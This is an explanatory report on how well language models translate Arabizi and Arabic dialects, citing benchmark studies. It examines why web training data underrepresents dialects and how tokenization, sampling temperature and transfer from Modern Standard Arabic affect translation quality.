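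Other automatic scores in the same paper contradict the claim. COMET scores were higher for MSA output than for English output in six of the seven models under every prompting strategy, and mixed for Llama. COMET isn't designed for comparing target languages either, so these scores don't establish that the MSA output was better.

The human ratings are more informative. Both raters gave MSA output higher adequacy scores than English output for all three countries, by 0.02 to 0.42 points. The differences could partly reflect the random sampling, which may have picked more output from strong models for one target language than for the other. Both raters were also native speakers of Arabic, not English, and one had written the reference translations. At most, the study supports the claim that meaning survived at least as well in MSA as in English.

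The paper also tested CometKiwi, a version of COMET that rates a translation without a human reference. It scored GPT-4o's English output at about 0.44 and Jais's at 0.47 to 0.51, although GPT-4o was far better by every other measure. CometKiwi compares the translation with the Arabizi source, and apparently it couldn't process Arabizi. GPT-4o did better as a judge when it had both the source and a human reference. Its adequacy ratings correlated with those of the human raters at 0.65 to 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking.

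### Tests of newer models

The most recent published test of Arabizi translation appears to be from November 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 remain untested. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (Mahdi, 2025) compared seven models on 100 Tunisian social media comments written in Latin letters. The models had to convert the comments into Arabic script and translate them into English. Mahdi wrote the reference versions for both tasks alone.

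| Model | Character error rate, conversion | BLEU, into English | METEOR, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | 12 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 9 | 0.35 |
| Grok 3 | 0.23 | 2 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.26 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 1.29 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3 | 3.16 | 2 | 0.09 |

The character error rate is the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or change to get the correct version, divided by that version's length. Without any special training on Tunisian, Gemini's conversions needed about one correction per seven letters, though some of these apparent errors may be acceptable alternative spellings. METEOR is a translation score from 0 to 1 that gives credit for synonyms and related word forms as well as exact matches.

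Mahdi attributes the poor results of Grok, Mixtral and Qwen to a lack of North African text in their training data. This explanation doesn't fit Grok, which converted the comments better than GPT-4o Mini but scored far lower on translation. An error rate above 1 means the output was longer than the correct answer, so Mixtral and Qwen may have added explanations or other text. The test used 100 short comments and one person's translations as the reference, which is enough to separate usable models from unusable ones but not to rank Gemini, Claude and GPT reliably.

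The script itself affects how well models understand Egyptian Arabic. *Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same Egyptian comprehension questions in Arabic script and in Arabizi. In one set, models chose which of two solutions to an everyday practical problem was right, so guessing would score 50%. The 13 existing models scored between 56.5% and 66.1% in Arabic script but only between 51.7% and 53.8% in Arabizi, which is close to guessing. These were fairly small open-weight models, so the result doesn't apply to the strongest commercial ones.

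The researchers' own Nile-Chat models did much better. The researchers built them by further training Google's Gemma 3 on Egyptian text, about a quarter of it in Latin script. The largest version scored 70.7% on the same questions in Arabic script and 65.1% in Arabizi, so training on Arabizi can remove most of the gap between the two scripts. However, Claude produced both the Arabizi questions and much of the Arabizi training text. Nile-Chat may therefore have learned Claude's spelling habits, and nobody has shown that it would do equally well with messages written by Egyptians. Shang and colleagues also tested translation, but they list the scores under Arabic script and don't give separate figures for Arabizi.

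Moroccan models have similar training. *Atlas-Chat* (2024) includes translation examples and 16,920 instructions for converting Moroccan Arabic between the two scripts. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a larger collection of 458,000 Moroccan instructions that also covers both tasks. TerjamaBench, a test set by Momayiz and colleagues, has Moroccan entries in both scripts with English translations, so researchers could use it to measure how much translation quality a model loses when only the script changes.

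### Romanised Urdu, Hindi and other languages

Urdu, like Arabic, is often typed in Latin letters without fixed spelling. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms*, Khan and Akter (2025) tested translation into English with 2,000 sentences, each in both Urdu script and Roman Urdu. Every sentence contains an idiom, such as *oont ke munh mein zeera* (literally "a cumin seed in a camel's mouth", meaning "a drop in the ocean"). Since the sentences are otherwise the same, a difference in scores comes from the script and spelling.

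Gemini 3, the best model, scored 0.77 in Urdu script and 0.70 in Roman Urdu on XCOMET, a later relative of COMET. The chrF score of Meta's NLLB fell by more than half, from 21.14 to 9.65. The two declines are on different scales, but Khan and Akter found that dedicated translation systems in general declined most. GPT-5 drafted the Roman Urdu and three native speakers corrected it, so the spelling may be more uniform than in real messages. If so, the loss on real messages could be larger.

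Romanized Urdu and Bengali seem easier to convert into their usual scripts than Arabizi. A fine-tuned model in *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) scored 94.58 BLEU, compared with 84.67 for an earlier system, and *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) reports 77.82 for Bengali. Better models and different test data explain part of the gap between these scores and the 8.0 that May and colleagues reported. Another likely reason is that Urdu and Bengali have standard spellings in their own scripts, which give a converter a definite target, whereas an Egyptian word can have several spellings in Arabic script too.

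Converting romanised text into native script first can still help LLMs. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn babies by urgency, in five Indian languages and Nepali. Qwen3-80B scored 78.2 out of 100 on messages in native scripts and 70.5 on romanised ones. When GPT-4o first converted the romanised messages into native script, Qwen's score rose to 78.0. GPT-4o's score also rose, from 75.9 to 80.1, when it used its own conversions. Translating the romanised messages into English first gave smaller gains, to 77.1 for Qwen and 78.9 for GPT-4o.

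The task was classification, so the scores don't measure how well a converted message would translate. They do suggest that an LLM may have learned more about a language than it can use when the text is in Latin letters. No comparable study seems to have tested a modern LLM on the same Arabizi messages with and without conversion. Arabizi might benefit less, because dialect spelling is unsettled and the converter would have to choose among variants.

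Conversion also doesn't solve code-switching. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested 17 models on instructions that mixed romanised Indian languages with English, and accuracy fell steadily as the mixing increased. Larger models and more training on native scripts weren't enough to prevent this, and the paper concludes that models need training on mixed text.

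## How dialects and small languages go missing from training text

Translation models learn mostly from public web text, where messages like the one from the airport rarely appear. People write Arabizi mainly in private chats and publish mainly in MSA. The software that sorts web pages by language and quality also mislabels or discards some of the dialect text that people do publish.

### What people write and what they publish

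*AlcLaM* (2024), which presents a language model for Arabic dialects, notes that MSA dominates public collections of Arabic text, while dialect is common in social media posts and online reviews. The researchers therefore gathered social media text themselves and used a classifier to remove the MSA. This left about 3.4 million dialect sentences with 54.6 million tokens, which they believed was the first dialect collection of such breadth. The training text for *Jais 2* contains 624 billion Arabic tokens, over 11,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because the *Jais 2* text also includes some dialect and the two projects may count tokens differently.

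Researchers' priorities contributed to the imbalance. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of work on Arabic language software, describes an early focus on resources for Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Researchers expected these to work for dialects with some adaptation. The paper argues that each dialect needs its own resources, built from scratch.

Some dialect does reach the open web. *Finding Moroccan Arabic (Darija) in Fineweb 2* (2024) lists 4,003 sites with pages in Moroccan Arabic. The sites that contributed most were mainly news portals, and some of the text came from comments on general-interest sites. Only 39.5% of the sites were active in 2022 or later. A notice that Facebook had hidden most of a page's comments appeared more than 1,000 times in the text. A small language model trained on this text produced story-like prose and little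 conversation, so even genuine Moroccan web pages are a poor substitute for chat as training data.

### How languages share the web

Most large training sets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) processed 96 of its snapshots, dating from 2013 to April 2024. About 40% of the documents were in English. The paper turned the rest into a 20-terabyte training set that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Of these, 642 have no more than 100 documents each, and only 203 have at least 10,000.

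An older dataset, mC4, has a similar imbalance. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) calculated that 36% of its sentences are English and that a random sample has a 63% chance of being in one of eight languages, all European.

Speaker numbers are distributed quite differently. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes. They measured plain text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data (text that people have annotated or translated for training) by counting datasets in two large catalogues.

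| Class | Available data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 0.3 billion | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Much plain text, little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Very much plain text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
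| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Two billion people therefore speak languages in the bottom two classes. Languages with similar numbers of speakers can have very different numbers of Wikipedia articles. Joshi and colleagues compare two unnamed national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million articles, and the other with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

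These figures are from 2020, and many languages have gained data since. The classification also hides dialects, because it treats Arabic as one language with 300 million speakers.

### How software mislabels languages

Before developers can build a training set, they need to know which language each page is in. Most use a small, fast classifier, because larger models cost too much to run on billions of pages. The classifier usually converts a page's words and character sequences into numbers, adds them up and computes a confidence score for each language on its list. It can't choose a language that isn't on the list, so pages in that language are either discarded or labeled as another language. Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of the "Hawaiian" in mC4 was actually Twi, a language of Ghana.

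Rare languages suffer from a statistical problem even when they are on the list. Suppose that a language makes up a share $\pi$ of all pages, that the classifier recognises a share $r$ of them, and that it wrongly gives the same label to a share $f$ of all other pages. The precision, or the share of labelled pages that really are in the language, is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

A classifier with recall $r = 0.98$ and false positive rate $f = 0.002$ has a precision of 99.8% on a test set in which half of the pages are in the target language. If only one web page in 10,000 is in that language, then among a million pages the classifier finds 98 of the 100 real ones and wrongly accepts about 2,000 others, so its precision is under 5%.

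*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which a language classifier had a median F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 98% on benchmark data. When people checked the collections that the same classifier had extracted from the web, the median precision was 5%.

Classifiers also make more mistakes on ordinary web text than on the clean sentences developers usually test them on. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues asked more than 80 volunteers to label the language of lines from web pages. GlotLID, the classifier that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2, averaged an F1 of 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines. The two sets cover different languages, which may explain part of the drop. But the volunteers saw only pages that an existing tool had recognised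 as their language, so the test leaves out text that every tool misses.

LLMs weren't a better alternative in the same study. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6, although GlotLID had an advantage because its training data probably overlapped with some of the test sets. Newer LLMs may do better, but the cost of running them on billions of pages would still be an obstacle.

Even people find it hard to label Arabic text by variety. In CommonLID, different volunteers gave 2,043 lines two different labels, and for 1,218 of them both labels were kinds of Arabic. Many written sentences don't belong to a single variety. The labels also overlap, since "Arabic" can include both Modern Standard Arabic and every dialect.

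Dialect classifiers face the same ambiguity. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) reports how several models labelled 200 sentences from Beirut. One model, limited to a single country per sentence, assigned 129 to Lebanon, 32 to Syria and most of the rest to Jordan or the Palestinian territories. Another, which could choose several countries, accepted all 200 as Lebanese but also 180 as Egyptian and 160 as Tunisian. The best of the paper's new models accepted 184 as Lebanese, at least 173 for each of Lebanon's neighbours in the region, and only 9 as Tunisian. This result is sensible because neighbouring dialects share many sentences, but most web classifiers give each page a single label.

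Fedorova and colleagues dealt with the confusion by merging eight Arabic dialects into one "Arabic" label. This avoids false precision without deleting any text, but developers who rely on the label can't tell how much dialect text they have or give it more weight in training.

Script causes further errors. An earlier version of the same tool could recognize Serbian only in Cyrillic letters, although many Serbians also write it in Latin ones. As a result, half of the text labeled "Bosnian" in a major web collection was actually Serbian. Arabizi is even harder to identify because its spelling varies so much.

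Kreutzer and colleagues found that some of the worst data was for languages in a script they aren't usually written in. In one collection of translated pages, every sampled sentence in Urdu script was usable, compared with 0.5% of those supposedly in Roman Urdu. The Latin-script sets for Arabic and Japanese were also among the worst, and mostly contained other languages or material that wasn't language.

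The article on Moroccan Arabic gives an idea of how much these errors matter for one dialect. Its authors ran their own classifier, Gherbal, on documents that GlotLID had already labelled for FineWeb2:

| GlotLID's label | Documents | Moroccan according to Gherbal |
|---|---|---|
| Moroccan Arabic | 5.8 million | 37,352 (0.64%) |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 600,000 | 15,000 (2.5%) |
| Standard Arabic | 24.2 million | 0 |

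The first row means that over 99% of the supposedly Moroccan documents were probably something else. Arabizi, in the Latin-script row, makes up more than a quarter of all the Moroccan documents that Gherbal found, but anyone who wanted it would have had to search through 600,000 documents.

These findings call for caution because the researchers were promoting a competing product, though their manual review supported its choices. They also checked the data before Penedo and colleagues applied their quality filters, so the final version may be cleaner. Gherbal confuses Algerian and Tunisian with Moroccan. It also averages its scores over a whole document, so it can miss a few Moroccan comments below an article in MSA. The researchers estimate that it misses about 10% of Moroccan text.

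The share of Arabic web text that is dialect is hard to estimate because the labels come from these unreliable classifiers. The figures imply about one document in Moroccan Arabic, written in Arabic script, for every 650 in MSA. Moroccan Arabic has 31 million native speakers, roughly a tenth of Joshi and colleagues' total for Arabic. Even if Gherbal had missed nine out of ten Moroccan documents, the dialect's share of the text would be far below its share of speakers.

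### How filters remove irregular writing

Developers next remove pages that look like spam, menus or garbled text. They can't read billions of pages, so they use simple measurements, such as average word length or the share of lines that end in punctuation. They usually base what counts as normal on edited text, which makes it harder for pages in dialect to pass.

To be included in FineWeb2, a page first needs a high enough confidence score from the language classifier. Penedo and colleagues set the minimum for each language at one standard deviation below the median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. The minimum for Arabic was 0.88, which removed about 5% of the documents. A page that mixes dialect, MSA and French is more likely than a news report to fall below such a minimum.

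The page also has to contain at least two very common words of its language, from a list the researchers derived from reference texts such as Wikipedia. For one group of quality measures, they set the limits to exclude exactly 10% of the language's Wikipedia text, or of another reference collection if the language had no Wikipedia. Chat-like writing will probably fail these tests more often than encyclopedia text, because it has less punctuation and more varied spelling.

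Penedo and colleagues applied an additional filter to about a third of the languages, those where contamination seemed to exceed 10%. For some small languages, over 90% of the documents labelled as that language were in a larger related one. The filter kept a document only if it contained a word typical of the small language and rare elsewhere, or if its web address indicated the language. In a check of three languages, this raised precision by up to nearly 30%. But the filter can remove a genuine page if its writer spells the typical words differently.

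This risk is serious for Arabic dialects because they have no standard spelling. *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization* (2024) gives the example of the Beirut word for "small", pronounced roughly *zghiri*. Some people spell it as it sounds (زغيري), while others use the MSA spelling (صغيرة). A filter built for one form may miss the other. Penedo and colleagues tuned their rules on nine languages, including Arabic but none of its dialects separately, so their tests don't show how much dialect text the rules remove.

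Filtering noisy web text more strictly can also remove much of the correct text. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger language classifier to web text in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, and raised the share that was actually Oromo from 2% to 33%. For Lingala, spoken in Central Africa, the share rose from 8% to 80%. In both cases the filter also removed half of the correct sentences, leaving only a few thousand. *Jais 2* relaxed the filtering rules for Arabic. The previous version rejected documents with even a little noise, while the new one rejects only those that are mostly noise.

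### Bibles, Wikipedia and machine translations

Religious and encyclopedic texts make up much of what remains for small languages. Penedo and colleagues found that 70% of FineWeb2's language sets get more than half of their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because missionaries and volunteers have published in languages that few others use online. But language classifiers also learn many small languages from Bible translations, so they recognise religious text better than a recipe or a joke in the same language. As a result, the collection contains an even larger share of religious text than the web does.

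Much of the other material is unusable. Kreutzer and colleagues had 51 volunteers check about 100 lines from each of 205 language sets in five web collections. Less than half of the text was usable in 87 sets, and 15 had no usable text at all. Developers had overlooked this partly because the largest languages dominate the averages. In mC4, 93% of sentences were correct when the researchers weighted languages by size, but only 72% when each language counted equally.

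The quality of training text matters as well as the amount. Across 21 languages, the amount of data had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the scores of a translation model trained on similar text, while the estimated number of correct sentences had a rank correlation of 0.73.

Even fluent text in the right language may be machine-translated. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took pairs of web sentences that software had matched as translations and joined the pairs that shared a sentence. For example, "hello" with *hola* and "hello" with *olá* became one group of three languages. The resulting dataset had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

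The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences in only two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translations of sentences that appeared in many languages, because publishers were unlikely to pay people for poor translations of the same text into eight languages. In the ten languages with the least data, the average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most.

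Conversation and opinion made up 40.1% of English sentences with seven or more translations, compared with 22.5% of those with one. When the researchers searched for a sample of the sentences with seven or more, most came from low-quality articles, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers write these articles in English and translate them in bulk to earn advertising revenue.

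The 57% figure in this study is the share of sentences in the translation collection that appear in at least three languages, though people sometimes cite it as the share of the web that is machine-translated. Only 9.4% of unique English sentences had any translation. The pages date from 2017 to 2020, before LLMs made translation easier, and the study can't cover languages that no translation tool supports. Its conclusion about smaller supported languages is still plausible. The developers of ParaCrawl told Thompson and colleagues that, for such languages, removing pages made with common translation plug-ins eliminated most of the sentence pairs the project had collected.

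Wikipedia is a well-documented example of how machine-translated text can return to training data. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a 2025 article from MIT Technology Review. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-written text.

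Wikipedia can be the largest online source for a small language, so a developer collecting text in that language is likely to include its articles. A model trained on articles that an earlier program produced learns that program's mistakes as normal usage, and people can then use the new model to write more articles. Bad pages can also distort the filters that select training text. Penedo and colleagues found so much English in some Wikipedia editions that their lists of common words for those languages contained many English words. Each step in this cycle is easy to observe, but nobody has measured how many of a current model's errors come from it.

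Wikipedia's own software makes such translations easier to produce. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, the MinT tool, available since 2023, uses several open models, including Meta's NLLB. It supports more than 70 languages that other services don't. This helps editors who can correct a draft, but it is dangerous when editors publish drafts in languages they can't read.

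### Collections made for Arabizi

Since the web yields so little Arabizi, researchers have had to ask people for it. The best-documented large collection comes from BOLT, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Song, Fore and colleagues explain in *BOLT Egyptian Arabic SMS/Chat and Transliteration* that earlier DARPA programmes had improved the processing of news and broadcasts. BOLT was meant to do the same for informal text in Chinese, Egyptian Arabic and English, with a focus on translation and search.

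The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for research, collected 262,026 messages with just over a million words. More than 99% of the messages came from archives that Egyptians donated from their phones and computers. Donors could delete messages or black out parts of them before uploading. The rest came from pairs of volunteers whom an automated system texted and invited to chat about anything they liked. Staff then read all the messages and removed personal information and messages in other languages.

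The conversations converted from Arabizi into Arabic script contain 287,022 words, or 28% of the corpus. Annotators corrected 3arrib's output to a consistent Egyptian spelling but left words they had marked as English or French unchanged. Such collections are small because this work is slow. The whole corpus has about a million words, far fewer than the web data for any major language.

DARPA's needs also determined which dialect the data covered. The documentation doesn't explain why the programme chose Egyptian, but a Moroccan or Algerian collection would have served a different purpose. As a result, the data covers Egypt, where Arabizi has since declined most clearly, but not Algeria, where people kept writing it.

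Other collections are mostly smaller or serve narrower purposes. In *Unraveling the Linguistic Complexity*, Jbel, Taoussi and colleagues had to create their own dataset to train a classifier to distinguish MSA from Moroccan Arabic in Arabic and Latin letters. *Jais 3* (2026) uses two test sets for converting Moroccan and Egyptian between the two scripts, each with 1,000 examples per direction. These test sets can measure a model's skill but are far too small to replace the private messages from which people learn to read Arabizi.

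## How scarce data becomes worse translation

When a dialect makes up only a small part of a model's training text, the model can split the dialect's words into too many pieces, have too few examples of them to learn from, misapply what it has learned from related languages, or produce the standard language when the user wanted dialect. Splitting mainly affects Arabizi, and the last problem arises only when translating into a dialect.

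### Rare spellings become many tokens

A model can use only the tokens in its vocabulary, a fixed list that developers build before training. Most developers use byte-pair encoding. Computers store text in bytes, with one byte for a Latin letter and two for an Arabic one. Byte-pair encoding starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens and GPT-5's about 200,000.

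The table uses an invented vocabulary that contains each individual character and five longer tokens: *my*, *love*, *ab*, *bi* and حبيبي, which is *7abibi* in Arabic script. Every row means "my love".

| Text | Split (invented example) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| my love | my · love | 2 |
| حبيبي | حبيبي | 1 |
| 7abibi | 7 · ab · i · bi | 4 |
| 7bibi | 7 · bi · bi | 3 |
| 7abebe | 7 · ab · e · b · e | 5 |

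The model has to learn that three sequences mean the same thing, and that the 7 here is a consonant, not a number. If it has never seen one of the spellings, it may copy the word or guess another word that starts with the same piece, as the model Körner and colleagues trained did with *irrtümlich*.

Researchers measure this splitting in tokens per word. In the example, it is 4 for *7abibi* and 1 for "my love". But "my love" is two words, so *7abibi* takes only twice as many tokens to express the same meaning. Comparing total tokens in translations of the same text avoids this distortion.

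Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared token counts for the same 2,000 Wikipedia sentences in 200 languages. The table shows how many tokens some of the translations needed for each token of English. ByT5 is a Google model that uses single bytes as tokens, and Shan is a language of Myanmar.

| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | NLLB | ByT5 |
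|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.01 | 1.64 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Bulgarian | 5.51 | 2.64 | 1.31 | 1.89 |
| MSA | 4.40 | 3.04 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Shan | 18.76 | 15.05 | 1.94 | 3.94 |

NLLB's figures are lower because its developers gave rare languages extra weight when they built the vocabulary. Using single bytes as tokens still leaves languages unequal, because each Shan character takes three bytes. But it could suit Arabizi, because *7abibi* and *7bibi* would differ by only one token.

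Newer vocabularies have narrowed the gap for MSA. *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (2024) reports 5.38 tokens per Arabic word for LLaMA 2 but 1.93 for Jais. *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo* (2026) gives 2.18 for Qwen2.5, about 1.4 times the English rate. It also reports that adding 27,032 Arabic tokens reduced the figure on another sample from 2.08 to 1.77. These tokens came from Wikipedia and filtered web text in Arabic script, so they wouldn't reduce the number of tokens Arabizi needs.

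*The Algorithmic Unconscious* (Boisnard, 2026) reports the only available measurement for Arabizi. On ten sentences, GPT-4.1 needed 1.62 times as many tokens for MSA as for English, 1.59 times as many for Maghrebi Arabic in Arabic script and 1.86 times as many for Arabizi. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the similar figures for MSA and dialect are plausible because the two share many letter sequences. Petrov and colleagues also found that a model built for Arabic split Levantine dialect into about as many tokens as MSA.

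Some languages still face much larger differences. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured how many tokens per word 11 vocabularies use for African languages. With GPT-5's vocabulary, the median was 1.88 times the English figure, but the ratio was 7.4 for Amharic and 8.92 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Somide treats these ratios as relative costs, which probably overstates the cost for languages such as Zulu, which can express in one word what takes several in English.

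Extra tokens cost money because most commercial LLM providers charge by the token. *The Token Tax* (2025) calculates that output costing $5 to $20 in English would cost $10 to $40 in a language that needs twice as many tokens. It also estimates that training would cost four times as much, assuming computing time grows with the square of the text's length. Petrov and colleagues timed an older model and found that processing time grew roughly in proportion to length, so the fourfold estimate may be too high for short texts. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) studied 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results and tended to live in regions where the service was already less affordable.

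Splitting a sentence into more tokens doesn't necessarily make its translation worse. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna et al., 2019) describes a Google model trained to translate between English and 102 other languages. Doubling the model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the number of tokens per sentence, especially in low-resource languages. Yet for the 25 languages with the least data, the average BLEU score rose only from 26.18 to 26.96 for translation into English, and fell from 12.90 to 12.75 for translation from English.

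Where a word is split into tokens may matter as much as how many tokens it becomes. According to *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026), vocabularies with similar numbers of tokens per Arabic word differ considerably in how well their tokens match meaningful parts of words. Token counts are therefore a good guide to price but a weaker one to translation errors.

### How often the model sees a dialect

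A model that translates many languages usually learns from all their sentence pairs together. The training software draws pairs at random, and developers control how often it draws each language. If language $i$ has $n_i$ sentence pairs, a common formula for its share of the draws is

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}.$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature. At $T = 1$, each language gets a share proportional to its data. Higher temperatures make the shares more equal.

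Suppose a developer has 100 million pairs for a standard language and 100,000 for a dialect, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. At $T = 5$, the ratio of draws becomes $1{,}000^{1/5}$, or about 4 to 1, so the dialect gets about a fifth of the training draws. The table shows the effect over 100.1 million draws, equal to the total number of pairs.

| Temperature | Dialect's share of training | Average times the model sees each dialect pair | Average times it sees each standard pair |
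|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 31 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 20% | 201 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 48% | 483 | 0.52 |

Arivazhagan and colleagues tested this on 25 billion sentence pairs, with from tens of thousands up to two billion pairs per language. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation from English.

| Model | 25 languages with the most data | 25 languages with the least data |
|---|---|---|
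| A separate model for each language | 29.34 | 11.72 |
| One shared model, $T = 1$ | 28.63 | 6.24 |
| One shared model, $T = 5$ | 28.03 | 12.75 |
| One shared model, $T = 100$ | 27.20 | 12.87 |

At temperature $T = 1$, the small languages scored only about half as high as they did with separate models. Raising the temperature to 5 lifted them above their scores with separate models but lowered the largest languages' scores by 0.6 points. Raising it to 100 hardly helped the small languages further and lowered the largest languages' scores by another 0.8 points.

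High temperatures work less well when they repeat the same few sentences too often. The model may then overfit, memorising its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. A model that has seen 100,000 dialect sentences about 200 times each may translate them almost perfectly and still fail on a new spelling.

The *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) notes that a model can overfit a small dataset before it has finished learning from the large ones. One remedy is to repeat the small dataset less early in training. The sampling temperature controls this repetition, with higher values repeating small datasets more. In *Multi-task Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), raising the temperature gradually from 1 to 5 gave better results than keeping it at 5, both for languages with a lot of data and for those with little.

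The best temperature also depends on model size. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models of four sizes on 15 languages. The two smaller sizes showed the usual trade-off, in which higher temperatures helped small languages and hurt large ones. The two larger sizes did worse at temperatures of 3 or more than at 1 or 2, often even on small languages. Gujarati made up less than 0.1% of the full dataset, about the same share as the dialect in the example above, so this finding could apply to similarly unequal data.

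Languages in a shared model also compete for its capacity. The model has a fixed number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a change that improves one language can make another worse. Shaham and colleagues measured this with

$$I = \frac{L_{\text{separate}} - L_{\text{shared}}}{L_{\text{separate}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error on test translations. A negative result means that the other languages interfere, and a positive one means that they help. For example, if the error is 2.0 for a separate model and 2.1 for a shared one, $I$ is −5%.

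In one test, English–Spanish pairs made up a fifth of the 75 million training pairs. Interference from the other languages was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At about 700 million, training on the other languages improved translation into Spanish.

Arivazhagan and colleagues found that translation quality declined as they increased the number of languages in their Google model from 10 to 102. But adding languages also added competing data. When Shaham and colleagues held the total amount of competing data constant, the number of languages made little difference. Quality therefore more likely declined because the Google model was too small for its 25 billion sentence pairs.

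More recently, *ATLAS* (2025) also found that larger models transferred more knowledge between languages and had less interference between language pairs that interfered with each other in smaller models. Larger models don't solve the shortage of data, though, and developers can't raise a dialect's share of the training data if a web classifier has labelled all the text "Arabic".

### Help and interference from related languages

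A model can learn some dialect words from MSA text. If it has learned from MSA that كتاب means "book", it can use that to translate the same word in Moroccan Arabic. Researchers call this transfer.

Transfer is stronger when the model translates into a language it already writes well. In the study by Arivazhagan and colleagues, translation into English from the 25 languages with the least data averaged 21.63 BLEU with separate models and 30.56 with a shared model that translated only into English. For translation out of English into those languages, sharing raised the average only from 11.72 to 12.98. The researchers argue that every pair translated into English gives the model practice in writing English, whereas a model that translates out of English has to learn to write each language. This suggests that MSA data will help a model understand a dialect more than write one.

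Related languages help most when there is very little data. Shaham and colleagues found that with 118,000 English–Spanish pairs, adding French helped more than adding Chinese, provided the model was large enough. With 15.2 million pairs, the choice of language made little difference. Most dialects have very little data, so adding MSA and neighbouring dialects should help.

Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *From FusHa to Folk*, tested transfer between MSA and dialects with models that analyse text but don't translate it. For several dialects, a model trained on MSA was competitive with dialect models at labelling parts of speech or finding names. It was weaker for most dialects at judging whether a comment was positive or negative. The researchers attribute this to idioms, spellings and forms of negation that don't occur in MSA, all of which also matter in translation.

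Adding other dialects to the training text doesn't always help. The Algerian model in Khalak and colleagues' study was trained on only 20 million tokens, yet it often did better on Algerian than a model trained on 5.8 billion tokens from many dialects. They consider this to be evidence of interference. The models also had different vocabularies and training settings, so the comparison doesn't prove that the other dialects caused the difference.

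Transfer can cause errors when two varieties use the same word differently. In MSA, عافية means "health", but in Moroccan Arabic it means "fire". The spelling and therefore the tokens are the same, so only the context can show which meaning is right. If the word means "health" in nearly all the model's training examples, the model may translate a Moroccan warning about a fire as a remark about health.

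A model can also misinterpret a word in one dialect by giving it the meaning it has in another. ماشي means "OK" in Egyptian Arabic but "not" in Moroccan Arabic, so a model that applied the Egyptian meaning to the Moroccan phrase *machi mochkil* ("not a problem") would translate it as "OK, a problem".

Transfer also helps little with words that a dialect doesn't share with its relatives. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I didn't see that glass of water", whose MSA, Egyptian and Jordanian versions have no written word in common. A model trained only on the MSA version has to guess the Egyptian one from partial similarities, such as the related words for "water".

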